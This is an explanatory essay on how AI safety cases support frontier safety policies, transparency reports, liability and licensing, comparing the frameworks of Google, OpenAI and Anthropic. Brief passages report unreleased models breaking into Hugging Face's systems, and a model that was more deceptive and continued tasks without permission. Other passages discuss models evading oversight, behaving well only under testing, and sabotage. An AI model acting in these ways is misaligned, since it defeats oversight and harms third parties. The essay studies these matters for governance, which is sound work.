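# How safety cases can support responsible scaling policies, transparency reports, liability rules and model licences

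## What a safety case is and who uses it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades, for systems such as nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since about 2024, researchers, government institutes and several AI companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

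The people who decide whether a powerful model may be released to the public (directors, officials, sometimes a judge after the event) mostly cannot work through the raw test results themselves. A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking a release is safe in a form that other people can check and challenge. It could support the policies companies adopt for themselves, public safety reports, liability rules and licences.

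### The four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

The objective defines what "safe enough" means. It can be a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of a disaster of a given size, or a comparison. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, commonly aim to show that their cars are at least as safe as a human driver. Some industries set two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower limit needs no further work, and in between the operator must bring risk as low as is reasonably practicable. For AI, Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on stand-ins for risk, such as whether a model has passed a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a stronger safety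 argument.

The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and keeps dividing those until each is narrow enough to assess with evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree. Breaking the argument down this way lets a reviewer check separately whether the claims, if all true, would establish the objective, and whether the evidence gives good reason to believe each claim. These two questions are otherwise easy to confuse.

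Evidence can be almost anything observable, including test results, mathematical models, expert judgement and records of the company's own procedures. The scope states which version of the model the argument covers, who can access it, which safeguards are in place and how long the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample case whose scope allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and add-on software, and for a set amount of further training. Once the model goes beyond these limits, the developer has to prepare a new case.

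People easily confuse a safety case with a test report, a checklist or a system card. A test report might record that a model answered 60 per cent of a set of hard virology questions correctly. A safety case also has to include an argument about whether that score is dangerous. A checklist shows that the developer followed the recommended steps, but the model may still be dangerous. A system card (or model card), which developers now usually publish with a new model, describes the model's training, test results and limitations. System cards are the closest of the three to a safety case because they contain much of the same evidence, and Buhl and colleagues think some of them already make a safety argument implicitly. However, they usually lack a stated conclusion about risk and an explanation of why the evidence is enough to support it.

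The British Ministry of Defence's standard on safety cases, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes in its own account, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Comprehensibility deserves more attention than it gets, because an argument that only its authors can follow is of little use to a board of directors.

### From developer to decision-maker

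Normally, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and someone with authority then decides whether to go ahead. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a loop in which the reviewers and the decision-maker can each send the case back with objections. In some industries, a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

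Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case for a model that reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. The safety case supplements the assessment of the model's residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. An internal governance body must find that risk acceptable before external release. Google may consult outsiders, but its own staff write the safety case and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In announcing an earlier version of the process, Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as an "assessable argument" without specifying who assesses it.

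Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against release. This presumption affects how much weight they can give to the most common kind of AI safety evidence, a test that finds no problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. AISI says that a developer who relies on a failed attack in a safety case must also argue that the attackers were capable and had good reason to try hard.

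Best practice in other industries is to begin the safety case during design and keep it up to date until the system is retired, but Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases focus almost entirely on the moment of release. Engineers disagree about how far safety cases can be relied on, and there is little evidence that they reduce accidents.

### What a developer can argue

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, and most later work has kept this scheme.

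In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if a user, or the model itself, tried to make it happen. The developer works out how someone might cause the harm with the model, designs tests of the tasks that any such plan would require, and shows that the model fails them even after extra training meant to help it succeed. The weak point is the first step, because the developer may not think of every method that a determined user would.

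In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing the harm but argues that protective measures, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, prevent it. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. Many researchers use "control" only for measures against a model that might itself work against its developers, so "safeguards" is the better general term.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even where it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. But a model might behave well only while it is being tested. In a deference argument, the developer first shows that other AI systems judge safety at least as reliably as human experts do, and then relies on those systems' judgment.

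Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these kinds of argument roughly in order as models grew more capable, and some have already made the first move. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, only inability arguments had reasonably established methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A company in that position can no longer rely on an inability argument. Actual safety cases also tend to mix the kinds of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats overlap between categories as normal, and a developer might well rely on inability for cyberattacks and on safeguards for biological risks in the same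 document.

### The four instruments

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan for managing severe risks across all its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve examples, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most of these policies centre on if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to taking stated measures if a model reaches a stated threshold. Crossing the threshold obliges the developer to write a safety case, or to write a stronger one than before.

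A transparency report, such as a system card, is a document a developer publishes about a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Some of this publishing is voluntary, and some is now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, includes transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks. When a safety case is used for transparency, the developer publishes all of it or a summary, so the public can read the company's reasoning as well as its test scores. Buhl and colleagues also describe a more private variant, in which developers must give their safety cases to a regulator who has no power to stop a release but learns from reading them.

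Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, a developer is at fault if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is responsible however careful it was. A safety case can serve as proof of care, so it matters most under negligence, where a court has to work out what the developer knew and whether its precautions were reasonable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses the voluntary commitments that leading developers and the White House announced in autumn 2026. It argues that if companies must show that their risk controls are sound and an outside auditor tests that claim, courts will later be able to tell recklessness or negligence from a true accident. The paper discusses audited controls and does not mention safety cases, but the same reasoning applies to them.

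A licence is the official permission required to train, use or release a model. A safety case can be a condition of that permission, as it already is for nuclear plants and offshore oil installations in some countries. AI licensing has moved from academic papers into industry proposals. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a standards body funded by the AI companies should test frontier models. Submission would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Either scheme would amount to a licence once passing became compulsory, but either could rely on standard tests alone, without a safety case.

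The consequences of a poor safety case depend on which of the four mechanisms it supports. A company that fails to meet its own scaling policy has broken a promise, and one that publishes a weak transparency report suffers embarrassment and perhaps a fine. A developer with a poor case may lose a lawsuit years later or, if it needs a licence, may be unable to release the model.

### One policy, many cases

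Frontier safety policies and safety cases cover similar ground, and readers of the AI literature often confuse them. A safety case concerns one system in one setting, while a frontier safety policy applies to every frontier model a company makes, including those not yet designed, and so has to be general.

Buhl and colleagues describe three ways a safety case can support a responsible scaling policy. First, it documents that the developer has followed the policy for a particular model. Second, it allows the policy to be flexible. A company that cannot say in 2026 exactly which filters a 2028 model will need can promise that its safeguards will be sufficient, then show that they are in a later safety case. Third, it requires the developer to justify assumptions that the policy takes for granted.

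Justification is the most demanding of these. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at the point where a model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Even if a developer fully documented that its model falls short of that point, Buhl and colleagues would consider the case incomplete until the developer also explained why models below the threshold are safe enough to release. A slightly weaker model might do just as much damage when used by someone slightly better trained. Because companies wrote their own thresholds, a case that accepts them without question shows only that the company has followed its own policy.

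### An invented example

A hypothetical developer releases a model in two versions, to anyone with an account, through its own online service. Its frontier safety policy sets a capability threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses when it gives novices meaningful help in making them. Here, a novice is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, as defined in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025).

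Version 1 falls below the threshold. In trials, novices who use it get no further than novices with an ordinary search engine, so the developer makes an inability argument. Version 2 crosses the threshold. Novices who use it without safeguards get much further, so the developer can no longer make that argument and has to show that its protective measures bring the risk back down.

For an objective, the example borrows the illustrative figure from Buhl and colleagues, who count risk as unacceptable once a system has a one in ten million chance a year, or more, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The case for version 2 then looks like this:

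- Objective: as released, version 2 has less than a 1 in 10,000,000 chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.
  - Claim 1: the model and the filters around it block harmful requests. Evidence: attacks by a hired red team, a group that tries to get past the safeguards.
  - Claim 2: the developer finds ways round the blocks and fixes them quickly. Evidence: results of a reward scheme for reported flaws, and records of repair times.
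  - Claim 3: the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy, are secure. Evidence: break-in tests and audits of staff access.
  - Claim 4: the developer monitors use for signs of misuse and acts on them. Evidence: detection rates in trials, and records of banned accounts.

The claims cover two routes to version 2. Blocking, repair and monitoring apply to people who use the developer's service. Security applies to people who steal a copy, and it has to work alone because a thief can remove the other protections. The tree also depends on an unstated assumption that novices who reach version 2 by one of these routes are the only serious danger. This leaves out, for example, a trained biologist with a grudge. In their own worked case, Clymer and colleagues make this kind of assumption an explicit claim, which is safer because reviewers can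 then challenge it.

"Quickly" in the second claim needs a number too. In that worked case, the developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly found attacks and assumes it can correct any rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues say the month is a placeholder for however long a real company would need.

The objective is far stricter than it may look. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten novices a year make a serious attempt and that version 2's full help would give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is about 10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100. To bring that below 1 in 10,000,000, the safeguards must defeat all but 1 in 100,000 attempts. To confirm that rate directly with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to make roughly 300,000 independent attempts without success.

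No red team will do that, so the developer has to estimate the number indirectly. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring effort by timing how long red-team members take to get each harmful request answered, then comparing that time with an estimate of how long real novices would keep trying. That estimate comes largely from surveys of experts, so the figure at the top of the tree can be no more reliable than their guesses.

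There is also no agreement that one in ten million is the right figure. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper gave 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over an entire deployment. For a one-year deployment, that is ten thousand times looser. Most published company policies give no explicit number for risk.

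## How crossing a capability threshold calls for a safety case

Few companies put a number on the risk they would accept, so the if-then commitments in their policies depend on what a model can do, which is easier to test. Some policies require the developer to write a safety case if a test result is worrying enough.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most useful example. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, refers to the company as Google.

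### From a warning test to a release

To set a critical capability level, Google identifies a way a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 has five of these levels. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with high-impact cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one once its use has substantially sped up AI progress, and the higher one once it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

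The process then runs like this:

1. After a round of post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into a usable one), staff check whether general ability has jumped since the last full assessment. A big enough jump leads to a new one. So does the first outside release of any new frontier model.
2. In the full assessment, testers run early-warning evaluations, which are tests of particular routes to harm. They give the model extra tools and computing time, to imitate the systems that other people will later build with it.
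3. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which sits "marginally earlier" than the critical level. Without that gap, a model could cross the critical level before the next round of tests.
4. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.
5. If the model reaches the critical level, staff build and test safeguards, estimate the residual risk, and write a safety case to support the estimate.
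6. An "appropriate governance function" accepts or rejects that risk before any general release.
7. After release, monitoring and incidents may lead staff to revise the case. Material changes go back to the governance function.

Reaching an alert threshold does not always lead to stronger safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the response plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was a bad guess, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google moved it for that reason or for convenience.

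When Google judges residual risk from misuse, it also considers marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival has released an equally capable model with few protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. A safety case could then succeed without showing that the model is safe in absolute terms.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". There are two such levels so far, one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. At a tracked level, staff must still assess residual risk and get approval for release, but they do not have to write a safety case.

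A tracked level marks a danger that is smaller than a critical level but already needs managing. It is easy to confuse with an alert threshold, which warns that a critical level may be near. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, points out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain the difference in practice. Whether a model that helps people make weapons requires a safety case therefore depends on an undefined distinction.

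The same analysis criticises Google for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. A safety case needs to be reviewed by someone with the power to reject it. Google presumably has such a reviewer, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is a board committee or a manager who is also responsible for meeting the launch date.

### How the requirement changed between versions

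Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced version 2.0 of the framework in February 2025. This version was the first to require a safety case, and it did so for models that reached a critical level for misuse. Staff developed the case alongside the safeguards, a corporate governance body reviewed it, and the model was released generally only if that body approved.

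Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models at the advanced AI-research levels, so a model could need a safety case even if it was never released to customers. Google made this change because such a model might act in ways nobody had directed, and because Google would probably be using it to build further models.

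Version 3.1 keeps this rule for "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. It also has the governance function approve the residual risk, whereas version 2.0 had it approve the safety case itself. The safety case now supplements the assessment. This may be only a difference in drafting, but it allows the governance function to accept the risk while doubting the safety case's argument.

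### The paired reports at OpenAI and Anthropic

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits the work between two documents. One is a Capabilities Report, which gives the results of automated tests that staff run first. Each test has an "indicative threshold", and reaching it suggests that the model may have become dangerous. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a real capability threshold, or whether finding out requires slower work such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming.

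If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It should list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to the safeguards against it, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, estimate the residual risk and state any notable limitations. The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

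OpenAI's framework has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. A model at High could make known kinds of severe harm much more likely, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In 2025 the company had not yet specified the safeguards for development at Critical. It promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

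Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased model called Astra did so well in early tests that, in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused any work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security rules, without waiting for a final finding. OpenAI announced that finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which named Astra the company's first model to reach Critical.

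By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework. It announced the rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to meet legal requirements, which leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

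OpenAI acknowledges that its paired reports parallel Anthropic's. Until version 3 replaced them in February 2026, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded standards of protection. ASL-2 was the ordinary standard and ASL-3 the next one up. One threshold, which METR quotes, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 protection.

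*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how version 2.2, the last before the change, worked. Capability and Safeguards Reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and with a separate trust that oversees the company. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that people with realistic resources would be highly unlikely to get consistent help towards a catastrophe beyond what other tools offered. It also had to state in advance what evidence would show that the risk was staying within the accepted range. It had not yet defined the outcomes that its ASL-4 safeguards should achieve.

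| | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Alert threshold just below the critical level | Indicative thresholds on automated tests | Tests at intervals of time and of computing power |
| Document due at a threshold | Residual risk assessment with a safety case | Safeguards Report | Safeguards Report |
| Who decides | Unnamed "governance function" | Company leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
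| What may stop | Outside release and, for AI-research risks, high-risk internal use | Release at High, development at Critical | Training of more capable models |

### An argument or a list of measures

Google requires what it calls a safety case. Anthropic's older policy required something similar. The company had to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and most serious threats, and then show that its safeguards achieved a stated outcome.

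OpenAI's version 2 is harder to classify. It lists claims that a Safeguards Report might establish. For misuse, these include that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, and that the people with access are trustworthy. Claims like these, each supported by evidence, form the basic structure of a safeguards argument. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance. OpenAI could complete every part of the report without committing to how sure it must be that the claims are true.

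Most of the other policies are closer to lists of measures. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere described measures such as refusals and output monitoring without specifying which applied at which capability level. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, specified this for its first three levels but not for the fourth. By METR's count in December 2025, all twelve published policies included protective measures for released models, but only nine had capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none, so under their policies no test result would automatically call for a safety case.

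Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent for a version of its policy earlier than 3.1. A company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would still have scored only 54 per cent.

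The detailed scores are more relevant to safety cases. No company scored above 25 per cent for proof that its safeguards against misuse met its own standard. None scored above 10 per cent for setting that standard in numbers, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, for explaining why its pairs of thresholds and safeguards would keep risk tolerable.

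These scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. They checked whether a commitment existed, without judging its quality. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's policy, which came third. Some of the low marks arise because a company that leaves the details to a later safety case loses points for not giving them in advance. Leaving them until later is reasonable if the safety case appears and someone competent reads it.

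### How wide the margin has to be

Google does not quantify "marginally earlier". The right gap depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer needs to react, and a rough calculation suggests it should be large.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete in half of attempts doubles about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, a developer that wants t months of warning before its models reach the danger level has to set its alert threshold below that level by at least a factor of 2^(t/3.6).

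| Time to cover | Growth in task length | Highest safe alert threshold, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 82% |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 56% |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 31% |
| 12 months | 10 times | 10% |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can handle 40-hour tasks (an invented figure). A developer tests every three months, and its newest model manages 23 hours. At METR's rate, the developer's models will reach 41 hours by the next test. An alert threshold at 36 hours would give only a little over two weeks' notice before they reach 40.

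The margin also has to cover the time it takes to respond. If tests are three months apart and the developer then needs three more months to build safeguards and write a safety case, the six-month row applies, and the alert should go off at about 12.6 hours, less than a third of the way to the danger level. Google allows for some of this, since it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

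For the same reason, an inability argument, which claims that the developer's models are too weak to do the harm, needs an expiry date. If the latest model is at half the danger level, the argument holds for one doubling, or 3.6 months. If the model is at a quarter of that level, the argument holds for two doublings, or a little over seven months.

The table's short expiry dates apply when a developer wants to carry a safety case over to updates and successors. A case for one fixed version can reasonably last longer, because the model's weights stay the same and its abilities don't double every few months. People do find better prompts and tools for a released model, and for this reason OpenAI treats any one test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A sensible case would expire on a set date or at the next substantial change to the model, whichever came first.

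Task length is also only a stand-in for the dangerous ability. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a novice trying to make a pathogen may need one good answer at the right moment rather than a week of unbroken work. Other abilities may grow faster, slower or in jumps. The table is a guide to the size of the problem, but a developer would have to work out a separate margin for each threshold from its own tests.

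InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have suggested requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a shared capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is even further removed from any particular harm than task length is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

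### Whether a case at release comes too late

Even with a generous margin, a safety case that staff write just before release can change little about how they built the model, which is why Feakins and colleagues object to the focus on release. They point out that aerospace engineers do test the effect of bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in testing. In AI, the usual argument is that the developer looked for problems at the end and found none.

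By the time a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has already made some of the most important choices. It has decided whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, and perhaps whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case written afterwards can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway. They also argue that, although researchers recommend safety cases for AI because other industries have used them, that record doesn't support a version that leaves out how those industries work.

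Google's framework is open to this criticism because Google could train a model past a critical capability level and keep training it without a safety case. Staff must secure the model's weights during development, but the framework requires a safety case only for outside release and, for AI-research risks, high-risk internal use.

The reply is that this is a fault in how companies have used safety cases, which they can fix by starting earlier, as other industries do. Feakins and colleagues include separate branches for development, deployment and the period after release in their own sample argument. They acknowledge that some earlier writers on AI safety cases also discuss development, but consider those discussions far too brief.

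OpenAI moved partly in this direction during 2026, after problems with unreleased models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored some access. In July another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such harm can happen before there is a release to approve, which is a strong reason for a safety case to cover internal use and testing.

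In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this type. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release.

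A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the finished model does not exist yet. The evidence has to come from smaller runs, earlier models and tests of the new model's containment. OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

Refusing a release can also influence later design, because AI companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, which was less than a month old, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and release a better-behaved successor.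 That would correct the later training, but the successor would inherit OpenAI's choices about the original data and design, which Feakins and colleagues most want a safety case to reach.

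## What happens when a developer cannot make the argument

A capability threshold protects people only if a failed safety case changes what the developer does next. A developer that cannot show its model is safe enough can delay the release, add safeguards and rewrite the case, or release the model more narrowly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 the company required intensive red-teaming before general release, but accepted access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers. The developer can also release the model anyway and give a reason, such as that competitors' models already pose the same danger.

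A developer can delay, add safeguards or narrow the release without changing its original safety standard. If it instead goes ahead and gives a reason for doing so, it is usually changing the standard, and a case that fails under one standard can easily pass under another. Anthropic made such a change in February 2026, which is the best-documented example because the company published both the old and new texts.

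### The promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This standard is absolute because what counts as acceptable does not depend on other companies.

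Anthropic put an exception to this promise in a footnote. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. At first the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to regulate. The pause was therefore always conditional, but many readers took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

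The old policy also required something close to a safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement to write the case.

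### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, was still the latest in early December. Its main table separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, such as filters, access controls and red-teaming | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
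| New chemical or biological weapons: a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same, but for much better resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | The model will not commit such sabotage |
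| Automated research: models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Finish ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the model's alignment, improve its red-teaming and publish externally reviewed reports | No user or insider, up to a top-tier state or the company's own chief executive, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

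The phrase "strong argument" appears in the right-hand column, among the recommendations that Anthropic says it will strive to advance but cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI. It states no such expectation for new weapons, and for automated research it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, infers that Anthropic does not expect to meet a recommendation unless it says so. If he is right, Anthropic's commitment to a safety argument is weakest for the most capable models.

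For new weapons and automated research, Version 3's industry-wide recommendations would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. The old policy treated this level of security as Anthropic's own future obligation, but Version 3 includes it only in the recommendations for the industry.

The middle column includes substantive work. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress, and it can complete every item in its plan without showing that the resulting risk is acceptable.

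### One weak case under two standards

Version 3 also lets Anthropic, like Google, defend a decision by citing marginal risk. The earlier example of the invented developer shows how much this can matter.

Without safeguards, version 2 of the developer's model carried a yearly risk of about 1 in 100 that novices would kill 1,000 people or more with a biological weapon. The limit was 1 in 10,000,000. If the developer can show only that its safeguards defeat 99 per cent of attempts, the remaining risk is 1/100 × 1/100, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is 1,000 times the limit, so under an absolute standard the developer has to delay.

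Now suppose a rival already sells an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 90 per cent of attempts. The result depends on what the novices do once version 2 is also available.

| Situation | Yearly chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Only the rival's model is available | 10 in 10,000 |
| Version 2 is released and half the novices use it instead | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| Version 2 is released and every novice tries both models | 10.9 in 10,000 |

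If half the novices switch, releasing version 2 cuts the total risk almost in half, so under a marginal standard the same weak case that required a delay now supports a release.

But a novice whom one model refuses may try the other. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one model helps is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 per cent. The release then raises the total by about 9 per cent, or 0.9 in 10,000 a year, which is 900 times the developer's original limit. A marginal argument therefore depends on predicting how malicious people choose between products, which is harder than testing one's own filters. The rival can also cite version 2 when it defends its next release, so each company can use the other's model to justify its own.

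Anthropic has set itself some requirements for using this argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its own contribution is small.

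As under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. They now do this by approving a Risk Report, a regular public account of the models' dangers. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This check is useful because the people who want to release the model can no longer accept the excuse by themselves. However, Anthropic does not define a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so would presumably decide when the board and the trust need to vote.

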